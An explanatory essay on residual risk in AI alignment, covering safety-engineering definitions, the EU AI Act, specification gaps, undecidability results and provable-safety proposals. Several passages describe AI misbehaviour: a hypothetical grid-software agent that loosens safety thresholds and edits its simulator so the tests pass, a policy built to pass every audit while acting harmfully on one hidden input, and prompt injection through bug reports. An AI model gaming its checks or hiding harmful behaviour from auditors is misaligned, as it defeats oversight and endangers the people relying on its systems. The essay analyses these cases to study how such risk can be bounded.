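# Residual risk in AI alignment: rare and unspecified situations, deliberate attack, and whether the remaining risk can be bounded

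## What residual risk means and why its limits are disputed

Residual risk is the chance and severity of harm that remain after people have applied their chosen safety measures. The idea comes from safety engineering, where designers have long accepted that no product is free of danger. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, it is the risk that remains after developers have written rules for a system, trained it, tested it and examined its internals. Few researchers dispute that some risk remains, but they disagree about whether anyone can put a limit on it.

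### The term in engineering and law

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and residual risk as the risk that remains after risk reduction. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a ladder can be called safe even though someone might fall off it. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society.

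The drafters discourage the word "safe" for this reason. They also explain the word as meaning protected from *recognized* hazards, so a product can count as safe while it has a danger nobody has noticed. A later vocabulary, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), includes a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk.

Somebody has to decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the structured safety arguments that AI developers might owe the public, calls this person the "risk owner". There may be more than one risk owner. Electropedia (2013), an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user adds more measures.

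Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to choose measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, consolidated text as of 27 July 2026). Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have set beforehand.

The article leaves open how much risk is acceptable. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out that the AI Act does not settle this, and that the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, deliberately leaves it to organisations, regulators and sector norms. They argue that a residual risk is acceptable only if there are credible limits to the harm, someone can publicly justify who bears it, and the judgement stays open to revision. On this view, a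 possible catastrophe is not acceptable just because it is unlikely, but a fairly frequent failure may be acceptable if people can contain and repair it.

A second gap, more important here, is that Article 9 applies its acceptability test only to measures that address the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". Other risks are identified from data that the provider gathers after the system is on the market, which may be after an unforeseen failure has happened. The article also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. So the legal duty covers less than what engineers call residual risk.

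The duty also does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

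### An agent that maintains software

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write text. It reads bug reports, edits code, runs tests and deploys the changes, mostly without a person watching.

The company begins with a specification, a statement of what the agent must and must not do. Part of it is in ordinary words ("ask before changing who has access to what"), and part may be formal, such as a rule in logic that no action may reduce the number of customer records. If a customer exercises her legal right to have her data deleted, the rule forbids the deletion, which its writers would never have wanted. This is an unspecified situation, meaning a case that the specification leaves out or classifies differently than its writers would on reflection.

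Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. The proof also needs a world model, which describes the environment, including which servers exist, what each command does to the database and when the backups run. Given that description, the company might prove that no sequence of permitted commands destroys a customer record without authorisation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states in its definition that the guarantee holds relative to the world model. If an engineer later connects a second database that the description omits, the proof remains valid, but records can still be lost.

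Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. Researchers might examine the agent's computations for signs that it will disable a failing test instead of fixing the fault.

Article 9 probably would not cover this agent if it looks after an online shop. The listed uses fall in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that not every system in those sectors counts as high-risk. If Article 9 does not apply, the company would have to decide for itself how much risk to accept.

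### Three sources of the risk that remains

What remains after all this is of three kinds, and they call for different responses.

Some residual risk comes from known failures with a known small probability. Suppose a company learns from its AI agent's logs that one configuration change in 50,000 takes the service down for a few minutes. The company can multiply that rate by the number of changes and the cost of an outage, then decide whether more checks are worth the money.

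Some residual risk comes from known kinds of failure whose probability nobody knows. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a bug report, and an AI agent may follow them. Security staff can rehearse this attack, called prompt injection. But its frequency depends on how many attackers try it and how skilled they are, and nobody can determine either from last month's logs.

The rest comes from failures that nobody has described. Describing one removes it from the group, but some examples are clear in hindsight. Van Lier and colleagues mention playground equipment that has burned children as the climate has warmed, a danger that a designer who thought only about falls would have missed. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines a case close to the maintenance agent. A model instructed never to attack software detects an unknown flaw in a widely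 used cryptographic library. It never exploits the flaw, but it avoids the faulty function through an unusual workaround, which may reveal where the flaw is.

Failures move between these groups. Once someone has described a new failure, engineers can count how often it happens and eventually estimate a rate. Failures can also move back, because a measured rate may no longer hold after the developer replaces the underlying model.

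### The argument that some risk always remains

The reasoning behind the pessimistic view runs roughly as follows.

1. Every specification is finite, and so is every programme of tests and inspections.
2. The situations that a general-purpose system can meet in use are open-ended.
3. In some of the situations that nobody has covered, the system would do harm.
4. Adversaries look for those situations, so the system meets them more often than it would by accident.
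5. Therefore some risk remains, whatever measures the developers have applied.

The rule "run no command that is not on this list" is one line long and applies to every situation the agent could ever meet, so a specification's finite length does not by itself prove that it leaves situations uncovered. However, a short rule may fail to sort those situations as the people who wrote it would want, and the impossibility theorems discussed in *The Specification Trap* (2025) concern this kind of failure. Inspection is also limited, because classical assurance of critical components depends on near-complete understanding of their behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that such understanding is considered infeasible for AI.

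Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the inputs and outputs of capable systems are effectively unbounded, so no evaluation can "close the denominator" of the failure probability and no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance. That conclusion does not quite follow from unboundedness alone. Pollsters can estimate the opinions of millions from a sample of a thousand or so because they can sample from the people they care about. Developers of AI systems often cannot do the same, because the deployment distribution, meaning the mix of inputs and circumstances that a system meets in use, differs from the mix in testing and keeps changing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a million safe miles behind it. If human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars, the old record may stop being good evidence.

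The premise about harm carries most of the weight, and logic alone cannot establish it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, contains a useful counterpoint: an incomplete specification is not by itself an unsafe one. Write G_H(π) for how well a policy π, a complete way of behaving, scores by the human objective, and G_S(π) for how well it scores by the written criterion. Suppose that for every policy

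G_S(π) = a · G_H(π) + b, with a > 0.

The two scores may then differ for every policy yet rank the policies identically. A mismatch between what people wrote and what they meant therefore does not prove that the specification has a serious defect. The available actions matter too. Forgetting to forbid the deletion of records does no harm if the agent cannot delete them. But the premise is hard to deny for an agent with broad access to live systems.

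Adversaries make residual risk even harder to bound. Dalrymple and colleagues write that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but that users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

### A risk above zero and a risk without a limit

People conclude from this argument either that the risk is never zero or, more strongly, that nobody can put an upper limit on it. The premises support only the weaker conclusion, because a risk can be above zero and still below one in a billion.

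A little probability shows what is missing. Let C be the situations that the developers have covered and U all the others. Then

P(harm) = P(harm | C) · P(C) + P(harm | U) · P(U) ≤ P(harm | C) + P(U).

If a proof shows that P(harm | C) is zero, the chance of harm is at most P(U), the chance that the system meets an uncovered situation. The premises establish only that some situations are uncovered. P(U) could still be one in ten or one in a trillion, and attackers can raise it. The strong conclusion needs a further premise, that nobody can justify a useful limit on P(U), on the chance of harm within U, or on how bad that harm could get.

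The last of these does not require anyone to foresee the failure. If the company lets the agent work only on a copy of the customer database, it caps one kind of loss, even from causes that nobody has thought of. This assumes that the agent cannot reach the original.

Großmann claims that no one can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment, but allows that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. This claim is weaker than the strong conclusion, and it is compatible with a limit for one system in one setting, with its assumptions stated.

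### Why a very small rate may not be small enough

Suppose someone does establish a limit, and it is one failure in a million uses. If people use the system a million times a day, and each use is independent of the others, the expected number of failures is

n · ε = 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 per day,

and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is

1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

So about 37 days in a hundred have no failures, and the rest have at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same figures in a footnote, but their formula equates the expected number of failures with the chance of at least one, which is a good approximation only when n · ε is far below one. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure is about 99.9%. At this volume, the failure rate would have to be a thousand times lower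 to average roughly one failure every three years.

The assumption that failures are independent matters here. If all copies of the maintenance agent share one flaw, a rare event, such as a particular date, could trigger it everywhere at once. The average can still be one failure a day if all million uses fail together on one day in a million and none fail on the other days. A company that can repair one broken system every morning may not survive a million failures in one day.

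Großmann adds that a single deviation can spread if systems replicate themselves, and that competition may favour behaviour that people did not intend. In Großmann's view, making individual failures rare therefore does not make the problem "practically solved". That seems right, but the calculation starts from a known failure rate, ε, so it can show only that a limit is too loose to accept. It cannot be applied to failures that nobody has described, because their rate is unknown.

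Researchers mainly disagree about where such a number could come from, or what to do without it. Großmann argues that complete coverage is impossible and that societies should invest now in monitoring and resilience instead of waiting for a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues favor mathematical proof, which can give guarantees if the world model and the specification are adequate. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that the goal should be the safe use of AI rather than "safe AI", with engineers making the risk tolerable through the design of the whole system around the model. Angell and colleagues hold that evaluators can measure rare failures directly by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then correcting the estimate for the difference between the two versions.

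## The case that no finite specification covers every situation

The worry that no set of rules can cover every situation is much older than language models. Its informal version concerns how many things can go wrong in an ordinary situation, and its mathematical versions concern what anyone can prove or test about a program. The informal version holds up better than some recent theorems that researchers offer in its support.

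### Rowboats and contracts

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, hoped to build programs that represent their knowledge as sentences in logic and choose actions by deduction. His paper *Circumscription* (1980) describes an obstacle called the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list everything that has to be true for an action to work. For example, someone who wants to cross a river in a rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible. The boat also must not leak, and anyone can go on adding conditions.

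People cope by ignoring most of the list. *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of the same paper, gives the example of a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that seats two. The puzzle does not mention leaks or a nearby bridge, and solvers assume that neither matters. Circumscription formalizes this habit. The program assumes that the only objects with a certain property are those it can show to have it, so if it cannot show that something is wrong with the boat, it concludes that nothing is. McCarthy describes such conclusions as conjectures that the program already has all the relevant facts.

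McCarthy was writing about whether an action will succeed, but rules about harm have the same problem. "Delete log files older than 30 days" is a sensible instruction for the maintenance agent unless a court has ordered the company to keep the files or an engineer is using them to investigate a break-in.

Contracts have gaps for similar reasons. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) cites economic research on how firms respond. A producer that finds it hard to write down the terms of a deal with a supplier has a strong incentive to buy the supplier instead. The producer can then decide what to do when something unforeseen happens.

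Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this work on incomplete contracts to AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, draw on it to argue that a foolproof specification could require developers to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. For example, if whether an action is acceptable depended on 40 yes-or-no facts, with no pattern, a complete table would need 2^40 lines, about 1.1 trillion. If there were a pattern, the table could be much shorter, so the claim depends on how irregular human judgements are.

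Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers must accept less than a complete guarantee. They point to aviation, which keeps catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, but add that nobody can yet quantify the risks of AI as precisely. They propose a guardrail called Scientist AI, which would block an action if it were too likely to violate the safety rules under even one plausible reading of them. They accept that specifications have gaps without claiming that the resulting risk is unbounded.

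### Why a short rule can be hard to apply

A one-line rule can cover every situation, as the rule about listed commands does, but people still have to decide how its words apply in each case. With "never send data out of the company", for example, it is hard to decide what counts as "data" and what counts as "out".

When the maintenance agent installs a software library, its request reveals something about the company's software to the library's host. If a program crashes, the agent may send the vendor an error report that happens to contain a customer's address. The agent can hardly work if the company forbids all such messages, but allowing them means personal data can leave in an error report. The company can add definitions, but those are also written in words and can leave cases unclear too.

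Rules stated in more physical terms need less interpretation. A computer with no network connection cannot send anything over a network, whatever "data" means. But a rule against network connections is further from what the company cares about, since it stops useful messages along with harmful ones and does not stop an employee from copying the files to a disk.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two reasons why some tasks are hard to specify. The first is that the specification may be too complex. They treat a formal specification as a program that checks whether other programs comply, and report a conjecture that for many tasks even the shortest such program would exceed a million lines. The second is that people disagree about what some tasks require, such as what good content moderation is, and a longer specification would not change that. They propose specifying who decides. Societies have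 never managed to write down the correct punishment for every crime, so they wrote down how courts reach a sentence and how legislators may change the law.

The facts can also change after the rule is written. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. Better wording would not have solved this, because the relevant fact did not exist yet. *The Specification Trap* has a similar example about meaning. A developer trains a system to be "transparent", in the sense of explaining itself clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear explanations that do not match its internal processing. The paper concludes that the fault lies in specifications that people stop revising, rather than in specifications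 as such. Revision helps, but usually only after somebody has noticed the gap.

Großmann adds a caution about the claim that every specification has gaps. If people decide what they intended only after seeing the harm, they can call almost any bad outcome unintended, and the claim becomes impossible to refute. To test it fairly, people would have to record what they want before the system acts.

### Learning the rules from examples

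Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that machine learning cannot avoid this problem, even though a model can learn rules that nobody has written down. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules. But to teach a model a rule, they need examples that cover it comprehensively, and to produce those examples they would have to know the whole rule already. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

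This argument would also imply that models can't learn to translate French, since nobody can list every French sentence. Models do learn to translate it, because they generalise from the examples they get. No logical argument settles whether they generalise in the way people want.

AI systems do sometimes generalise badly. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. The reward was correct, since the agent got it if and only if it collected the coin. But the training examples fitted two goals, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level, so even a specification without gaps would not be enough to ensure that an agent generalises well.

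### Counting the ways that parts can interact

Failures can also come from combinations of parts that each work well alone. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post about rare failures, describes a self-driving car with 100 subsystems. Once engineers have fixed the easy problems, the rest come from interactions between half a dozen subsystems. By the post's count, there are 100^6, or a trillion, places where such problems can occur.

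That count is too high, because it treats the same six parts in a different order as a new combination and lets one part appear several times. The number of distinct sets of six is

C(100, 6) = 100! / (6! · 94!) = 1,192,052,400,

or about 1.2 billion. The correction does not help the engineers much. If they checked and repaired 10,000 combinations a year, they would need about 119,000 years.

However, as a commenter under the post points out, having many possible failures does not make failure likely. If each combination had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing an accident on a given trip, roughly one trip in 840 would have an accident. If the chance were a million times smaller, it would be roughly one trip in 840 million.

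How the risk is spread also matters. If a thousand combinations cause nearly all the accidents, engineers can find and fix them. If all 1.2 billion are equally likely to cause an accident, each repair removes less than a billionth of the risk. The post assumes something close to the second case, that rare problems are so different that fixing one does not fix the rest. This is plausible for some systems, but it is a claim about engineering that does not follow from the number of combinations.

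The post's other example is a fire insurer that finds a way to prevent each kind of fire after it happens. The frequent, medium-sized fires soon stop, but the ruinous ones remain, and the insurer no longer has the smaller fires as warnings. In the post's model, the expected loss is infinite because claims have no maximum. Commenters point out that real insurers cap their liability.

Losses can still be large enough to end a company. One commenter gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that a faulty software deployment ruined in about 45 minutes in August 2012. According to the commenter, the firm's tests could not have caught the error because they did not cover the change. The maintenance agent also deploys software, so it could cause the same kind of failure.

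### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose the company has a perfectly clear rule and wants a program that can read any other program and determine whether it obeys the rule. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that for almost any rule about behaviour, no such program can exist.

Rice's theorem concerns the function that a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. The function may be partial, because a program can run forever on some inputs. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs compute functions that have it and others compute functions that don't. The theorem states that, for every non-trivial property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property.

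The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program M and input i, whether M eventually stops when run on i. Now suppose a checker for P existed.

1. Consider a program that never gives any output. Suppose it lacks P. (If it has P, use the opposite property instead. A checker for one is also a checker for the other.)
2. Choose some program Q that has P.
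3. For any M and i, write a new program N. Whatever its own input x is, N first runs M on i, discards the result, and then runs Q on x.
4. If M stops on i, N behaves exactly like Q, so N has P. If M never stops, N never gives any output, so N lacks P.
5. The checker's verdict on N would therefore reveal whether M stops on i. Turing proved that no program can do this in general, so the checker cannot exist.

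The swap in the first step matters for safety because a program that does nothing usually counts as safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) omits the swap from its proof sketch, but it is easy to add. For the rule "never delete a customer record", let Q be a program that deletes one. Then N deletes a record if and only if M stops.

The theorem applies only to a program's behaviour, so anyone can still check how long a program is or which commands appear in it. It also rules out only a single checker that works for every program. Many individual programs are easy to verify, such as one that prints the date and does nothing else.

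Großmann lists related results about computing time. For example, verifying even simple properties of one common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, so they do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### Systems built from verified parts

Melo and colleagues accept that, by Rice's theorem, nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, but they are optimistic about systems built to be verifiable. They argue that developers can start with a finite set of parts that they have proved to have the right property, and combine them only through operations that preserve it. This gives infinitely many verified systems.

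A network with a fixed number of layers always stops, so in principle someone could check its output for every possible input. In practice, text has far too many possible inputs to check. A message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^800 possible values, more than 10^240.

Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. A "judge" program checks each output, and if the judge rejects it, the system gives a harmless default answer instead. Every output then passes the judge by construction. But writing the judge, which they call the main difficulty in practice, again requires someone to specify which outputs are acceptable.

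An agent runs a model in a loop, which might never end. A judge that looks at one output at a time also does not assess the sequence. The maintenance agent could copy a database, switch the website to the copy and delete the original. Each command could be acceptable on its own, but the sequence would lose any records that customers created after the copy but before the switch. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, which makes its behaviour decidable in principle but limits what it can do.

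Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that considering only finite, halting machines does not remove the problem. He concedes that an algorithm can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but adds that this may take far too long. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to go through. His main argument is that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. This matters because a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of those configurations.

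But a company needs a certificate only for the system it runs, and it can delay each update until someone has verified the new version, an option that Gumbau Mezquita also describes. The underlying theorem is that no single algorithm can predict, for every program, whether an update will preserve safety. This does not imply the paper's further claim that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, because a particular system can keep changing in ways that are easy to verify. For example, if a program can only display a greeting and replaces that greeting every day, its behaviour never settles, but a short proof covers all its future versions.

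However, waiting means the company gets its updates later and has to turn down some safe ones because nobody can prove they are safe.

### A policy that passes any fixed audit

Testing does not require a proof, but it has its own limit. Let T be the finite list of inputs that an auditor will test, and let x* be some input that is not on the list. Let s be a policy that behaves well on every input. Now define another policy:

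π(x) = s(x) if x ≠ x*, and π(x) = a harmful action if x = x*.

The policy π passes every test in T because it differs from s only at x*. An auditor who sees only the responses cannot tell π from s. Yao states as a theorem that, for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but is catastrophically unsafe on another input.

Gumbau Mezquita gives a version of this argument in which the system changes over time while the auditor adds more tests. At every stage, the system behaves well on exactly the inputs the auditor examines and badly on all the others, so it passes every audit without ever being safe.

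In both constructions, the policy's designer already knows the tests. This is a fair model of training on a public benchmark, but not of an audit that uses new, secret tests drawn at random. Gumbau Mezquita's system would fail such an audit almost immediately, because it behaves badly nearly everywhere. Yao's policy would probably pass, because it fails on only one input, which ordinary users are also very unlikely to encounter.

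So if the tests resemble real use, a failure that is hard to find by random testing is also hard to trigger by accident. This is no longer reassuring if real use involves vastly more inputs than the tests did or differs from them in kind, or if someone is looking for x* or planted it. Gumbau Mezquita claims only that perfect test results are logically compatible with such a system, not that one is likely to arise by accident.

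The construction also assumes that the auditor sees only behaviour. A verifier can instead read the program, and this can be enough to prove what the program does on infinitely many inputs. For example, if a program ignores its input and always prints "no", a one-line proof shows that it never prints "yes". Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time must miss something because it can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour, but this does not cover verifiers that read the program. A special exception for x* might stand out in ordinary code, though it probably would not in a neural network with billions of parameters.

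### Whether a tolerance for error makes checking easier

Yao argues that these barriers remain even if people accept a small error rate. The proof starts from a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of inputs. Checking this is coNP-complete. One counterexample shows that a policy is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that none exists. If the policy fails on one combination, its error rate is at least 2^−m. So for any tolerance below 2^−m, deciding whether the policy is acceptable is as hard as deciding whether it is perfect.

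Yao then says that society will demand an error rate of about one in a billion from powerful systems, and that this falls within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But the hard region lies below 2^−m, which gets smaller as systems become more complex, so one in a billion falls outside it for sufficiently complex systems. One in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is at most 29, and a computer could then try all the combinations one by one, since there are at most 2^29, or about 537 million. With m = 100, the hard region begins at about 8 × 10^−31, far below any error rate that people ask for.

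Yao also claims that robustly safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible network settings, so a random search would never find one. The proof uses a safety margin, the distance between a policy's inputs and the boundary where its behaviour changes, and Yao treats this margin as varying continuously with the settings. If it does, a policy whose margin is strictly above the required minimum keeps an adequate margin after any small enough change to its settings. It is therefore surrounded by other safe policies, which together have volume. Yao asserts the opposite at this step without justifying it.

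In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. This standard is looser than the theorem's, but the result suggests that safe policies are rare rather than absent.

Much of the pessimism comes from Yao's explicit assumption that a system counts as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any possible input. Engineers often settle for good average performance, but Yao rejects that standard because capable systems are optimisers and may seek out the cases in which the rules fail.

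### When the system itself finds the gap

This is the best answer to the objection that a bad input may be very unlikely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) turns it into a theorem. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent acts at random, it probably does little damage, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill.

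Now suppose the agent is extremely capable and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A random agent would hardly ever find this combination of changes, but a capable one finds it because the combination scores well.

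In Marklund and colleagues' model, a true reward r* measures how good each outcome is for the designer, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the agent maximises a written substitute, r̂. V₀ is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes, which they interpret as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. V̄ is the expected result when a fully capable agent pursues an objective that contains no information about those wishes. They take V̄ to be close to zero and far below V₀, because most worlds a powerful optimiser could create would be useless to people. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

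The theorem needs these conditions:

- The objective is fixed, and it scores outcomes rather than actions.
- The agent knows its environment and chooses whatever policy maximises r̂.
- Given r*, the written objective contains no further information about the environment.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
- What the designer values is independent of what the agent can bring about.

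Under these conditions, the agent's expected result can stay at or above V† only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the amount of information, in bits, that the written objective contains about the true one. On the right, p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the case that defines V̄. D measures how different two probabilities are:

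D(a ‖ b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Roughly, D reflects how much the designer must say to pick out a good outcome. The agent may be unable to reach that outcome, so the designer must also supply about 1/p alternatives.

If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the total information is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. AI companies already train on far more text than that, although most of it is not about what people value. Marklund and colleagues expect a much larger total. In their example, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. For D to be that large, good outcomes would have to be astronomically rarer than one in a thousand, because D grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. The formula is sound under its conditions, but the alarming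 totals depend on values of p and V̄ that nobody has measured.

The least realistic condition is that rewards are independent, which implies that an agent that learns one blackout is bad has learned nothing about the next one. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same reward, rewards are independent between categories, and p becomes the chance of reaching a category instead of a single outcome. They argue that p could still be tiny, since similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

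That depends on the categories. Suppose one of them is "the grid runs much as it did last year", and a capable agent can nearly always achieve it. Then p is close to one, and the theorem's minimum in the example above falls from 4 billion bits to about 4. This suggests that broad, easily reachable goals need less specification than ambitious ones. But 4 bits is only a minimum, and the designer still has to define "much as it did last year" so that a capable agent cannot meet the definition while defeating its purpose. The theorem does not cover rules about actions, such as "never modify the simulator". A designer can add such a rule for any failure that someone has already thought of. Marklund and colleagues agree that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but they are concerned that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

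The claim that random behaviour is safe also holds only where something else prevents the damage. In the grid example, somebody has to accept the agent's changes. But the maintenance agent deploys its own changes, mostly without a person watching, and a few random commands from an account with full access could destroy a database.

If an imperfect objective is dangerous because the agent is capable, then limiting capability should help, and Marklund and colleagues also prove a version of this. However tight the limit on the information in the written objective, the agent can do better than V₀ with some objective within that limit and some degree of optimisation, assuming that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out to be better than others. Developers already limit optimisation in a similar way when they keep a model close to an earlier version during training, or stop training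 early. The theorem shows that a suitable degree of optimisation exists, but it does not provide a way to find it before the agent has gone too far.

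## The case for proofs relative to a stated world model

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker for every program, but engineers can still build a particular system that they can prove things about. Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of research proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues named in 2024, starts from this possibility. Its supporters want the developer of a dangerous system to commit to a number, such as a maximum yearly rate for a certain harm, and to state the assumptions behind it so that regulators and others can challenge them. One of those assumptions is a description of the world, and most of the dispute is about how good that description can be.

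### The parts of a guarantee

Besides a world model and a specification, a guarantee needs a verifier, which is a program or procedure that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in the world that the model describes. For the maintenance agent, this could work as follows:

1. Engineers describe the servers, the database and the backups, including every state that each command might lead to.
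2. They write the specification in the same terms. For example, the chance of losing a customer record without authorisation must stay below one in a million per year.
3. The agent proposes a change and supplies a proof that the change meets the specification.
4. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof fails, the agent may not make the change, and a simpler program keeps the servers running.
5. A monitor watches the real servers. If one of them does something that the model rules out, the simpler program takes over.

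Without a world model, the company could only prove things about the agent's output, such as that it never issues a certain command, but whether a command loses a record depends on the database. The backup program is there because switching a system off is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving.

They accept guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A proved upper limit on the probability of a violation is weaker but still sound. They also accept an estimate of that limit that would become correct with enough computing time, but this guarantee is much weaker because the estimate could be too low when someone relies on it.

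Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Nobody can list all of these effects, so the model should err on the side of caution where it can. For example, it might allow a backup to take anywhere from one minute to six hours, and the proof would then have to hold across the whole range. People are even harder to predict than backups, so the model can list what a person might do without giving any probabilities, and the proof has to hold whatever the person does. Because of this caution, the verifier will reject many changes that would have been harmless.

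Dalrymple and colleagues also rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Part | Weak versions | Intermediate versions | Strong versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | No model (0), or a simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | A learned model that people test against scientific ones (2), or causal models that experts fully audit (3) | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics (4), or a proof that holds in every possible world and so needs no model (5) |
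| Specification (levels 0–7) | None (0), human judges' intuitions (1), or ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets (2) | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties (3), logic with learned concepts inside it (4), or rules that AI writes in parts and people audit (5) | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties (6), or everything people might want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | Nothing (0), or tests that are improvised (1), standardised (2) or partly random (3) | Automated searches for failures (4–5), or methods that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7) | Methods with known coverage after a finite time (8), a sound limit on the chance of failure (9), or such a limit with a proof that people can read (10) |

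In their view, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, which excludes ordinary testing. The levels measure strength, not difficulty, so the top level in a column may be unachievable. A single system can also combine levels, using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its users.

### The argument for designing systems around proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

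Proponents argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people don't need to understand the AI if they can control which of its actions take effect. Operators can require a safety proof for each action recommended by an AI they don't understand, and allow only the actions that have a valid proof.

This approach relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues report that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. People would need to trust those lines, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

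The argument also requires people to specify formally which actions are harmful. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that precise formal models of physical, digital and social systems are possible. Such a model is plausible for a database, but much less so for a society. They also distinguish a world that happens to turn out safe from one in which humanity has extremely high confidence of safety. By that standard, doubts about the model weaken the guarantee even if the proof is flawless.

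The history of bridge building gives the case some support. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers achieved this with approximate calculations and generous safety margins, without proving that their bridges would stand.

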